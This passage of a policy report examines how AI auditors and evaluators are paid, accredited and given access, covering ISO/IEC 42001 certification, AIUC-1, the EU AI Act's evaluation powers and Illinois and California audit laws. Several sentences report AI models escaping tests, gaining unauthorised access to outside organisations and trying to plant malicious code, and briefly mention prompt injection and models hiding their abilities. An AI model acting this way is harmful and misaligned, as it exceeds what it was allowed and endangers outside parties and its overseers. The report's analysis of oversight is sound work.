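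Its defenders can add that auditors have their own reasons to be honest. An auditor's report is worth buying only if other people believe it, and an auditor who misses something serious may be sued. Duflo and colleagues mention some evidence from a companion study that auditors with a reputation for accuracy charged higher prices even in Gujarat. Investors may also come to demand credible audits. Kahn reports that shareholders could sue a listed AI company that had failed to employ auditors if a model later caused harm and the share price fell.

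The fairness argument supports making developers pay for audits, but a levy or a pooled fund would do that without letting them choose their auditors. The arguments from growth and from the auditor's own incentives are harder to dismiss, and financial auditing has tested both for decades.

Arthur Andersen was one of the world's five largest accounting firms when it audited Enron, an American energy company that hid large debts and went bankrupt in December 2001. In 2000, Andersen earned about $25 million from the audit and $27 million from other work for Enron. Koivula and Tlaie write that Andersen ignored signs of fraud to avoid upsetting a valuable client. In 2002 a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice after its staff destroyed Enron documents, and Andersen collapsed as its clients left. The US Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005.

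Andersen had an excellent reputation and lost nearly everything, so a large potential loss (*L* in the inequality) was evidently not enough to keep its audit honest. The staff on the Enron account may have thought discovery unlikely. They also benefited personally from keeping the client, while the whole firm would bear any loss. The same could happen at a large consultancy whose AI evaluators depend on one important developer.

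The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, the main American response, left companies paying their own auditors. It restricted the other services an auditor may sell to the same client, had a committee of independent directors choose the auditor, and required the partner in charge of an audit to change every five years. It also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a non-profit that decides which firms may audit listed companies, inspects their work and can fine them. Three former heads of the US financial regulator supported compulsory rotation of audit firms, but Congress did not adopt it. Duflo and colleagues, writing in 2013, counted none of these reforms as a fundamental change to auditors' incentives.

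Credit rating agencies are another cautionary example. The companies that issue bonds usually pay them, and the large agencies had strong reputations before the 2008 financial crisis. Duflo and colleagues cite a study by Strobl and Xia, who compared an agency paid by issuers with one paid by investors. The two agencies' ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. In 2008 New York's attorney general reached an agreement with the agencies that they would collect payment upfront, much as the Northeastern researchers did with their pymetrics grant. This prevents a client from withholding the fee after a bad result, but it doesn't stop the client from hiring someone else next time.

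Financial audits still depend on payment by the auditee, and many companies would probably have far less outside scrutiny without it, so these cases don't prove that the arrangement is always unacceptable. They do suggest that reputation and liability aren't enough unless someone also regularly checks the auditor's work. Brundage proposes an AI version of the accounting oversight board, which would pay higher salaries than the government to attract experts and could fine auditors or withdraw their accreditation.

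Such a board could repeat a random sample of each auditor's tests, which is the most practical idea from Gujarat. The board would need the same access to Marlow's models and records that Keel had. If Marlow could refuse access, it would still have a say in whether anyone checked its auditor.

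## Accredited certification: Anthropic's ISO 42001 certificate

Companies that certify management systems already work under an accreditation body that observes their audits and can withdraw their accreditation. One such company, the American firm Schellman, has certified Anthropic under ISO/IEC 42001, the 2023 international standard for how an organisation manages its AI.

### The certificate and its scope

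On 13 January 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced that Schellman Compliance, LLC had issued the certificate and that the ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB), an American accreditation body, had accredited Schellman. The announcement describes the scope only as "our AI management system". The certificate, which Anthropic offers through its online Trust Center, has to state the scope more exactly.

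The certification appears to be current. An undated Anthropic help page lists ISO/IEC 42001 among the credentials the company "maintains". The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, also has an entry for the standard in its *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025), created or renewed on 21 October 2025. The help page covers commercial products, such as the API and Claude for Work, and refers users of the consumer products to a separate page. Users of the ordinary Claude app would therefore need to check the certificate's scope before relying on it.

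### From Anthropic up to the global body

Each organisation in the chain answers to another.

| Who checks | Who is checked | How |
|---|---|---|
| Schellman, the certifier | Anthropic | An initial audit in two stages, surveillance audits at least once a year, and a full audit every three years |
| ANAB, the accreditation body | Schellman | Office assessments and witnessed audits at least once a year, in a cycle of up to five years |
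| A regional group of accreditation bodies | ANAB | An evaluation every four years |
| Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated | The regional groups | Formal recognition |

The global body, Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated, took over the work of two older international bodies on 1 January 2026 and launched its own recognition arrangement, according to IAF's *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Launch Unifies International Accreditation Organisations* (2026). IAAC, the regional group for the Americas, describes the principle in *International recognition* as "accredited once, accepted everywhere". A hospital in Brazil should therefore be able to accept a certificate from Schellman without investigating Schellman or ANAB. The European Union's AI Act has separate assessors, called notified bodies, for some high-risk systems.

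Money moves up the chain too. The developer pays the certifier, and the certifier pays fees to the accreditation body.

ANAB opened its programme for accrediting ISO/IEC 42001 certifiers in January 2024, and 15 had applied by the time ANSI published *ISO/IEC 42001 AI Management Systems*. Schellman was the first to gain accreditation, in September 2024. Its chief executive, Avani Desai, who has an obvious interest in the subject, described the process in Accounting Today's *Schellman takes the lead as an AI watchdog*. ANAB, which had never taken anyone through the process before, watched Schellman audit Evisort, which sells AI software for managing contracts, and gave feedback over several rounds. It then watched an audit of StackAware, an AI risk company, and visited Schellman's office to examine its policies and procedures.

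During these months, Desai persuaded ANAB to relax its requirement that companies make their algorithms transparent to auditors. Desai argued that few companies would comply, because algorithms are often trade secrets. The change left open how an auditor should deal with bias and hallucinations without such access. It may have been sensible, since an auditor can check a management process without seeing an algorithm. But the firm applying for accreditation had helped to relax a requirement that its future clients disliked, and it soon had 26 contracts for the new certification.

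### What the certifier has to do

ISO/IEC 17021-1 sets general rules for certifying management systems of any kind. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, adds requirements for certifying AI management systems (ISO, 2025). Certifiers in ANAB's *ISO/IEC 42001* programme now have to meet both standards and a rule of ANAB's own. Schellman certified Anthropic six months before ISO/IEC 42006 came out, so the original audit could not have relied on the final version of that standard, but later audits should meet it.

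Much of ISO/IEC 42006 concerns competence. ISO's contents list has separate clauses on general and specific technical competence, how staff demonstrate their knowledge and experience, and the use of outside experts. BSI, the British standards body, explains in *BS ISO/IEC 42006* (2025) that this is because AI certification is a new market and certifiers' staff needed specific criteria.

A compulsory annex covers audit time. Under the general rules, a certifier must base the length of an audit on factors such as the client's size, complexity and risks, and record its reasons. Without this requirement, Keel, the invented auditor, could win Marlow's business by offering to do ten days' work in two.

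ISO/IEC 17021-1 identifies the client's fee as a potential threat to impartiality but permits it. It prohibits certifiers from selling consulting on management systems, and people who have advised a client normally have to wait two years before they can help audit it. The people who carry out an audit can't also decide whether to grant the certificate. Keel could not write Marlow's release procedure and then certify it, but Marlow could still choose a certifier it expected to be lenient.

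Accreditation bodies watch certifiers at work to see whether they follow the rules. ANAB's *Management Systems Accreditation Manual* (2021) requires ANAB to send as many assessors as the certifier sends auditors, not counting technical experts, and to watch the audit from beginning to end. If a client refuses to let ANAB observe, the certifier must remove ANAB's symbol from the certificate or withdraw the certificate. A client that switches certifiers for this reason can't get an ANAB-accredited certificate from the new one. Evaluators of frontier models have no similar power, since a developer who turns them away loses no certificate.

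However, a witnessed audit is a weaker test than the back-checks in Gujarat. The auditors there did not know which of their readings someone would repeat, while a certifier's staff know when ANAB's assessors are watching and will presumably be more careful than usual. The assessors may also watch remotely, because the manual's definition of "on-site" includes remote assessments.

Certifiers must also have procedures for complaints about their own work and about the companies they certify. They must suspend a certificate if the client seriously or persistently fails to meet the standard, or refuses a surveillance audit. ANAB can suspend a certifier, which stops it from issuing new accredited certificates for that standard. If ANAB withdraws the accreditation, the certifier must withdraw the accredited certificates it has issued, so Anthropic could lose its certificate because of Schellman's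 failings.

### What the certificate shows

To meet ISO/IEC 42001, a company needs an AI policy, clear responsibilities, and procedures for assessing the risks and effects of its AI. It also has to audit itself, have senior managers review the results, and correct what goes wrong. The standard lists controls, and the company decides which apply and gives reasons for leaving out the others.

This kind of audit is well suited to checking Marlow's promise that a committee approves every release, because the promise concerns a procedure. Keel could also check how Marlow had corrected any lapses. The audit is much less useful for checking Marlow's promise about biological weapons, because the standard requires Marlow to assess that risk but sets no limit on how often the chatbot may give dangerous instructions. A company that measured a serious danger, decided to accept it and documented the decision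 could still conform to the standard.

Anthropic's certificate shows that an accredited certifier examined samples of the company's records and practices at particular times and found that its AI management system met the standard within the stated scope. It does not show that any Claude model is safe. ANAB's manual likewise allows a certified company to put the accreditation symbol on documents about its management system, but not on a product or in any way that implies product certification.

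In its announcement, Anthropic says the certificate independently validates its "comprehensive framework" for managing risks, and lists rigorous testing among the key elements. The claim is about the framework, but a hurried reader could easily conclude that Schellman had tested the models.

In July 2026, 18 months after the announcement, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to plant malicious code in real people's software during the UK institute's test. The incident does not prove the certificate wrong, but at the next surveillance audit Schellman could reasonably ask how Anthropic recorded it, what caused it, and which procedures changed as a result.

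The public also learns little about how hard an audit was to pass. Anthropic's announcement links to the certificate and an overview of the standard, but not to an audit report. IBM obtained a certificate from Schellman for its Granite models in under three months, with no failures to meet the standard. IBM presents its result as evidence of mature management. It could also mean the requirements are easy to meet, and a buyer who sees only the certificate can't tell which explanation is right.

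### What a laboratory would need

Accreditation for testing laboratories, under ISO/IEC 17025, is more specific. A water laboratory might be accredited to measure lead by a named method within a stated range. If Keel had similar accreditation for testing AI, buyers would learn from its results about Marlow's chatbot as well as Marlow's procedures. ANAB's *Artificial Intelligence* page lists accreditation for certifiers of AI management systems and certifiers of people, but none for laboratories that test models.

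The water laboratory's method stays the same from year to year. NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025), an outline from the US standards institute, defines testing as a strictly specified and repeatable procedure. But NIST did not plan to prescribe particular methods, because it thought the field was moving too fast. For example, the UK institute's test of GPT-6 Astra was new, so no laboratory could have been accredited for it beforehand. A published, stable test would be easier to accredit laboratories for, but also easier for developers to train their models to pass.

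Laboratories also check their equipment on reference samples, such as water with a known amount of lead. The equivalent for AI would be a reference model with a planted fault, for example one that gives dangerous instructions in 1% of conversations on one subject. Keel would have to find the fault and estimate its rate correctly. Success would be encouraging but not conclusive, because faults that arise naturally in training may be harder to find.

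Keel would need to know its own error rates too. Suppose that it asks Marlow's chatbot 2,000 questions and an automated grader flags 12 answers, or 0.6%, as dangerous. Reference answers have shown that the grader catches 80% of dangerous answers and wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless ones. If the true share of dangerous answers is *p*, then

0.006 = 0.8*p* + 0.005(1 − *p*)

This gives a *p* of about 0.13%, or between two and three answers in 2,000. About ten of the 12 flagged answers were probably false alarms. Without the grader's error rates, Keel would have reported a figure nearly five times too high. It could also have reported a figure far too low if the grader had missed most dangerous answers.

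Finally, accredited laboratories take part in proficiency tests, in which many of them measure the same sample. The organiser scores each laboratory by its distance from the accepted value:

*z* = (laboratory's result − accepted value) / standard deviation

By convention, a laboratory with a *z*-score above 3 or below −3 has to find out what went wrong. If the accepted rate of dangerous answers for a model were 0.6%, with a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points, and Keel reported 1.3%, Keel's *z*-score would be 3.5. The organiser would have to freeze the model and its settings so that every laboratory tested the same thing. It would also need a reference model with a known fault rate, because an accepted value based on the laboratories' average could be wrong if they all missed the same problem.

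Laboratory accreditation depends on an industry of such supports. The new global body's remit includes accrediting producers of reference materials and organisers of proficiency tests, according to *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated*, a page from the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM). Equivalents would have to be built for AI testing.

A laboratory could reasonably seek accreditation for a test of model identity long before it could for a test of whether a frontier model would hide its abilities. Gao and colleagues set the false alarm rate of their identity test in advance and measured how often it detected a substituted model. Anyone with the model's public weights can prepare a reference sample for the test. Nobody has comparable figures for a test of whether a frontier model would hide its abilities.

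### The accountants' joint offering

ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't require certifiers to test a model's behaviour, but AIUC-1, a newer private standard for AI agents, involves technical tests. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), the specialist insurer that has donated to AVERI, created the standard. In August 2026 KPMG (2026), one of the four largest accountancy firms, announced that one of its AI products had earned the AIUC-1 certificate after more than 900 technical tests. These covered hallucinations, unsafe content and prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in a document or web page take control of an agent. Even if all 900 tests had been for the same kind of failure and none had occurred, the rule of three would put the upper bound on the failure rate at one in 300. The bound for each kind of failure is higher when the tests are divided among several.

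In October, the American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), the accountants' professional body, announced a joint offering with AIUC. The partners call it the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risks of AI systems and agents, according to *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026). It pairs AIUC-1 with a SOC 2 examination, in which an accountant reports on a company's controls over its information systems. It also includes quarterly retesting, which should catch some changes that a yearly audit would miss. The offering is in a pilot phase. The full launch is expected in early 2027, according to Journal of Accountancy, the AICPA's own magazine.

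Under the ISO system, separate organisations write the standard, certify companies and accredit the certifiers. AIUC combines more of these roles. Schellman, the first authorised AIUC-1 auditor, says AIUC provides certification, auditing and insurance. The scheme also has its own accreditation for auditors, which Sensiba, another accounting firm, holds provisionally until it completes a witnessed audit. KPMG, whose product passed the AIUC-1 standard, has joined the group of companies that helps to shape it. This arrangement is not independent supervision, although an insurer has a financial reason to avoid certifying dangerous products, at least for harms its policies cover.

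### Accrediting before the methods are settled

Certifiers argue that AI evaluators need the kind of outside supervision that certifiers already have. The White House accord on AI safety, signed in September 2026, calls for outside auditors without defining who qualifies. Desai (2026) responded in *Schellman CEO*, "Independence isn't something you simply declare. It's something you have to demonstrate." She wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of conflicts of interest and independent review of auditors' work, with accreditation where appropriate. Schellman sells accredited assurance, so it would gain from such rules. Patrick Sullivan of A-LIGN, a compliance firm with a similar interest, says in fathomai's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* that a business paid by the clients it assesses will always look partial, and that accreditors make sure everyone follows the rules.

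Accreditation could help buyers choose an auditor. Shea Brown, whose firm BABL AI sells audits and audited pymetrics in 2023, told fathomai that clients can't tell which evaluators are competent, and that accreditation is what he would build first. But he says in the same article that no hard standards define sufficient testing. An accreditation body could confirm that Keel keeps good records and has no shares in Marlow, but not that Keel's test for deception works if nobody has established how to test for deception.

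Critics fear that accrediting auditors too early would entrench weak tests. Once laws, contracts and insurance policies refer to a test, developers have learnt to pass it, certifiers have trained staff to run it, and buyers want to compare results from year to year, so all of them have reasons to keep it. Hiring software gives some support to this fear. In 2020, pymetrics and its auditors were still using the four-fifths rule, which regulators had published 42 years earlier.

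This objection applies much more to AIUC-1, or to any future laboratory scheme, than to ISO/IEC 42001, which contains no tests of models that could become outdated. AIUC updates its standard every quarter, so it can replace old tests quickly, but a certificate issued in March may not mean the same thing as one issued in September.

Critics also worry that accreditation would favour large accounting firms over research groups. Applicants to ANAB pay non-refundable fees, arrange audits for ANAB to watch, and maintain a documented management system of their own. A firm that already certifies information security has most of this in place, while a small laboratory that invents new tests would have to divert researchers to it. Scottish Financial News' *Demand for AI trust fuels new audit frontier* reports that Deloitte, EY and PwC are developing AI assurance services, a significant new source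 of revenue. Accountants' professional bodies also promote their members for this work. CPA Canada's *Accountants play a critical role in building trust in AI* (2025), which announced a joint paper with the AICPA, calls accountants "uniquely positioned" to help build trust in AI. fathomai warns that if evaluators don't organise, the largest incumbents may define the field by default.

So far, accounting firms in general have benefited more clearly than the largest ones. Schellman and Sensiba, which won early ANAB accreditation, are accounting firms outside the Big Four. KPMG, a Big Four firm, appears in the AIUC scheme as a certified company, not as an auditor.

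The qualifications for individuals have similar limits. ISACA, an association of technology auditors, offers an Advanced in AI Audit certificate. According to Data Centre Solutions' *ISACA launches 'groundbreaking' advanced in AI Audit (AAIA) Certification*, applicants must already hold a qualification in information systems auditing, internal auditing or accountancy. A researcher who had spent five years testing models for deception would need to earn one of those first. ANAB has accredited TRECCERT, a company that certifies professionals, for its ISO/IEC 42001 Lead Auditor qualification. This accreditation covers how TRECCERT examines and certifies people. The qualification concerns the management standard, so it is weak evidence that the holder can find a hidden fault in a model. fathomai goes further, writing that existing credentials in the field "often prove very little".

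Desai says that technical evaluators and assurance professionals bring different skills, and that neither background qualifies someone to assess every aspect of an AI system. An accreditation scheme could therefore assess conduct and test methods separately. Rules on conflicts of interest, record-keeping and honest reporting are well established, and Apollo or METR could follow them now without becoming accounting firms. Accreditation for a particular test could wait until somebody had measured its error rates, and could expire after a year unless new evidence supported it. A public register, such as the one California plans for AI auditors, could list the two kinds of approval separately to show buyers whether anyone had checked Keel's tests or only its independence.

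## The EU AI Act: access for regulators and outside evaluators

A certifier can examine Marlow's records only with Marlow's permission, and an evaluator needs the developer's permission to test an unreleased model. But under the EU's 2024 AI Act, the European Commission, the EU's executive, can order a developer to open a model for testing and fine it for refusing. The Commission's AI Office carries out these evaluations. A voluntary code of practice sets out when developers should bring in outside evaluators.

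Both apply to general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks. The strictest duties fall on developers of models with "systemic risk", roughly those capable enough to threaten public health, safety or fundamental rights on a large scale.

### When the Commission can test a model

The AI Office can evaluate a model on two grounds, according to the official text in the European Commission's *Article 92*. It can check whether the developer complies with the Act if the information it has already requested is insufficient. It can also investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from a scientific panel. The panel has 60 independent experts, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). After an alert, the AI Office has two weeks to decide whether to act, according to Stieffatre's *European Commission formalises creation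 of panel of experts to strengthen AI Office*.

If the AI Office doubted Marlow's compliance, it could proceed as follows:

1. The AI Office asks Marlow for documents and information.
2. If the answers are insufficient, it may hold a "structured dialogue" with Marlow about its internal tests and safeguards.
3. It consults the AI Board, which represents the EU's member states.
4. The Commission formally requests access through an API or other technical means, including source code. The request has to give the legal basis, the reasons, the deadline and the possible fines.
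5. The AI Office's staff test the model, or the Commission appoints independent experts to do so.

The Commission would judge whether Marlow had complied with the Act, not whether it had kept its own promises. The weapons promise would matter only as evidence of how well Marlow had assessed and reduced a serious risk.

### How deep the access can go

Article 92 leaves the details to a further regulation, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which has been in force since 10 August 2026. It allows access to a model's weights, to the computers that host it, and to its internal state while it runs, which the tester may also modify. This access can match or exceed what the developer's own employees have. Developers may not impose technical limits that seriously hinder the evaluation, and the European Commission can set a minimum connection speed.

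The Commission can also order a developer to switch off any logging that would record the Commission's tests. This addresses the same problem as the secure enclaves in Google's pilot, but the Commission would have to trust the developer to obey, since the order does not require the test questions to be encrypted.

Independent experts can come from the scientific panel, from a public call or through a procedure under the EU's financial rules, so the Commission presumably pays them. When it assesses their independence, the Commission has to consider shared ownership, management and staff, and any contracts with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months. It also has to consider whether the expert has worked for the Commission before. None of these factors automatically disqualifies an expert, which is probably necessary because most experienced evaluators have worked with a developer.

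Marlow could object to an expert, but the Commission may end the appointment in response only if the objection "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert fails the criteria. The arrangement therefore resembles the Gujarat experiment in that Marlow can't turn away an evaluator it dislikes.

The AI Office may have more power than it can currently use. About 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety before the new powers took effect, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. In July 2026, the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, announced in *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen* a plan to increase its capacity to evaluate models by 2027.

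### Fines and emergency orders

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If Marlow had a turnover of €2 billion, the maximum fine would be €60 million.

Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply of up to 50 pages, plus annexes. It normally has five years from the end of the violation to impose the fine, but each investigative step restarts this period, up to a limit of ten years.

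The Commission can act much faster in an emergency. If it sees an urgent risk of serious damage and initial evidence of a violation, it can temporarily keep a model off the EU market before opening formal proceedings.

### When the Code calls for outside evaluators

The AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them and reduce the risks. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) describes one way to do this. Developers that sign the Code's safety and security chapter must complete a full risk assessment before they put a model on the EU market. The assessment must always cover four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

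For each risk, independent outside evaluators have to test the model in addition to the developer's own team. The Code allows two exceptions.

The first is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one on the risk in question. The new model must score no higher than the earlier one on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor increases that don't materially raise the risk. The developer also must not foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause harm, or know of any difference in its design or safeguards that could materially increase the risk. The earlier model must have passed a full assessment, unless it was on the market before the Code came out in July 2025.

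Developers could stretch this exception, because an exempt model can apparently become the reference for the next one. If Marlow treated a 2% rise in a weapons benchmark score as minor, ten such rises in a row would compound to about 22% without any outside test. Marlow would have to justify each exemption to the AI Office, which might notice the trend.

The second exception lets a developer release a model without an outside test if it can't find a qualified evaluator. The developer must search early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Specialist evaluators are scarce, so developers may need this exception fairly often.

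### Who counts as qualified and independent

To qualify, Keel would need expertise in the particular risk, experience in evaluating models and good information security, and it would have to agree to protect Marlow's secrets. The Code suggests that individuals can show expertise with a doctorate, a widely used test they designed or three years' relevant work.

Marlow decides whether Keel qualifies and explains its choice to the AI Office. Keel must also have no "financial, operational, or management dependence" on Marlow. The Code doesn't state whether an ordinary fee creates financial dependence, or what share of Keel's income would be too much.

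In July 2026 the AI Office showed experts from 19 organisations a draft system for scoring evaluators on their qualifications and independence. The experts suggested clarifications, including on how to score financial independence, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. If the AI Office publishes clear thresholds, Keel could check before signing a contract whether the fee would count against it.

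The scoring system is for evaluators that developers engage. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) states that the workshop would not cover the requirements for experts the Commission itself appoints. Keel could therefore be independent enough to test Marlow's model for Marlow but not for the Commission.

### Adequate access and time

The Code promises outside evaluators "adequate" access, information, time and other resources. It doesn't define "adequate", but it defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing the risk. Its examples are more useful:

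- **Access** can include the model's activations, output probabilities and chain of thought, and the version with the fewest safeguards.
- **Information** can include the system prompt, relevant training data and earlier test results.
- **Time** should usually be at least 20 business days.
- **Resources** include enough computing power to repeat tests, and engineers to fix faults that would make the model look less capable than it is.

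Developers may limit access for security reasons, and much of the list applies only "as appropriate", so they have considerable discretion. The levels AL1 to AL3 that Charnock and colleagues proposed are one way to make the wording more precise.

Apollo had three days with GPT-6 Astra, far less than the 20 business days mentioned in the Code, which OpenAI has signed. This doesn't prove a violation, because the Code gives 20 days as an example and other evaluators may have spent longer on the same risk. But the AI Office can ask why three days were enough. OpenAI has to report to the AI Office what access and resources it gave outside evaluators, or have the evaluators do so.

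The report also has to include at least five random samples from each relevant evaluation. Suppose that 12 of the 2,000 answers in Marlow's weapons test were dangerous. The chance that five random answers would include at least one of them is

1 − (1 − 0.006)⁵ ≈ 3%

Five samples can show what a test looked like but are a poor way to check its result. Developers must therefore also provide any records that are important for understanding a risk, and the AI Office can ask for a larger sample.

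The AI Office normally receives the unredacted report. The public gets at most a summary, from which the developer can remove trade secrets and details that would weaken its safeguards. Outside evaluators control the publication of their own findings, within the limits of their confidentiality agreements.

### Free access after release

Once a model is on the market, the Code requires developers to give "an adequate number" of independent evaluators free access to its most capable version. Developers must also provide access to the model's chain of thought and to the version with the fewest safeguards, though they may give this access to fewer evaluators. They must publish their criteria for choosing among applicants. The exception for similarly safe models also applies here.

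Developers may not train their models on these evaluators' questions or the resulting answers without permission. They also may not take legal or technical action against evaluators for their tests or publications, much as the safe harbour proposals of 2024 recommended. "Technical" retaliation presumably includes closing an account. To keep this protection, evaluators must:

1. avoid deliberately disrupting the service without permission;
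2. not deliberately access or use people's confidential data illegally, and handle any they come across with care;
3. not deliberately use their access in ways that seriously endanger the public;
4. not use their findings to threaten anyone;
5. follow the developer's published procedure for reporting flaws.

Under that procedure, the developer can delay publication for up to 30 business days, or longer in exceptional cases.

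The protection appears to cover only the evaluators a developer has admitted. An uninvited researcher who finds the same flaw through an ordinary account would still depend on the developer's terms of use. The developer also chooses whom to admit, so it could exclude its most persistent critics, although published criteria would make this harder to hide.

### Who has signed, and what signing means

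Signatories include Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, according to extracts from the Commission's list published on the website AI for Less Suffering. xAI signed the safety and security chapter. Anthropic announced in July 2025 that it would sign. Meta refused to sign.

Developers don't have to sign the Code of Practice, but those that don't must show in some other way that they meet the AI Act's requirements. *General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a guide by the law firm AKD, explains that signatories can use the Code to demonstrate compliance with less paperwork and more legal certainty than under other methods. Following the Code is not conclusive proof of compliance, so a signatory can still face an investigation.

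### High-risk systems

The AI Act has separate rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or controls part of a medical device. Most developers of stand-alone high-risk systems will assess their own compliance. Under the Act, pymetrics could therefore assess its own hiring software, whereas New York City requires an independent bias audit.

Some systems need a certificate from a notified body, an assessor designated by a member state. These include some biometric systems and many products that already needed outside assessment under other EU laws, such as certain medical devices. The developer can usually choose the notified body and pays for its work, so even a designated body still has an incentive to please the developer.

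None of these duties applies yet. In July 2026, the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, including hiring software, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

### The questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained its enforcement powers. Developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

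By October, the focus was on the summer's security incidents: the attack on Hugging Face, and tests in which an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that both companies had volunteered documents, which the AI Office found insufficient. Virkkunen said the AI Office had asked developers about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models.

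On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could begin that month or in January. According to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), the Commission also wanted to know whether the attacks had affected any organisations in the EU. A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies.

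This suggests that the Commission had not yet used Article 92 to demand access to either company's models. It doesn't have to open a formal investigation first, so it could demand access at any time if it found the replies insufficient.

### Does the Act cover research?

Some lawyers argue that the Act doesn't apply to these incidents because they happened during research. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, according to the text reproduced in an online guide from the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group. The main model in the Hugging Face attack was an internal prototype, so it fits this exception closely.

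The exception is harder to apply to GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model that also took part in the attack. If Sol was already on the EU market, using it in an internal test would not clearly exempt it from the Act.

People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks properly during internal research. The Code supports this reading, since its signatories agree to assess and reduce risks throughout a model's development, including before release. But a voluntary code can't extend the Act to models that the Act excludes, so the Commission would probably have to connect the failure to a model that was already on the market or that the developer later released.

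The effects of the tests could also bring them under the Act. *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny*, which is about medical AI, explains that a trial can fall within the Act if it amounts to testing in the real world. OpenAI's agents attacked a real company during a test. OpenAI could answer that it had designed a closed test and the agents broke out. It is unclear whether an accidental escape counts as real-world testing.

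If the lawyers are correct, the Commission could demand employee-level access only once a model goes on the market, after the stage at which the Hugging Face attack happened. In that case, METR and Apollo could see more of OpenAI's early work under their voluntary agreements than the Commission could demand by law. The AI Office is also interested in that kind of access, and in November the European Commission's *Call for participants* asked experts for advice on embedded evaluations.

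## Illinois and California: a compulsory audit and a register of auditors

Illinois will require the largest developers of general-purpose models to hire an outside auditor every year from 2028, under the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315), which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. No EU rule imposes an equivalent duty. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois bill. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes it as the third state law built on the same template, after California's and New York's, with the audit as its most notable addition. An earlier version of SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI, would also have required an annual audit, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026).

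On 9 September, California enacted two laws about AI auditors. Under SB 813, a state agency will decide which auditors are expert enough to be called independent verification organisations (IVOs). AB 1405 creates a public register of auditors, and from 2029 only those on it may sell audits of compliance with the state's AI laws. Neither law requires developers to be audited.

### Who must be audited, and from when

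The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Performing that many operations would take just under four months on 10,000 chips that each performed 10¹⁵ operations a second. The audit requirement applies only to "large" frontier developers, which have trained such a model and, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

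These thresholds are easy to check but leave out small companies and small models. Governor Gavin Newsom raised this problem in 2024 when he vetoed an earlier safety bill, SB 1047. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) quotes his warning that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, and that regulating only the largest ones could give the public a false sense of security.

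Law firms have described the Illinois timetable differently because the Act gives dates for only three duties: the disclosure filing, the framework and the audit. The other duties begin when the Act takes effect. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives that date as 1 January 2027, which is usual for an Illinois bill that passes before June.

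| Start | Duty | Who must comply |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 (date in the Act) | File a yearly statement of owners, offices and contacts, and pay a share of the state's costs | Large frontier developers |
| 1 January 2027 (Act takes effect) | Publish a transparency report with each new model, report serious incidents within 72 hours, avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and protect staff who report dangers | All frontier developers |
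| 1 January 2027 (Act takes effect) | Send the state summaries of the risks from internal use, normally every three months | Large frontier developers |
| 1 January 2028 (date in the Act) | Write, publish and follow a safety framework, and hire an auditor every year | Large frontier developers |

In 2027, a large developer's transparency report must summarise risk assessments made under its framework, but Illinois does not require the framework until a year later. The gap should matter little, because California already requires large developers to have a framework.

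### What the auditor examines

The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with Section 10 of the Act, which covers the framework, the transparency reports, the summaries of internal risks and the ban on misleading statements. The duties to report incidents to the state and protect whistleblowers are in other sections, so the auditor doesn't have to check them.

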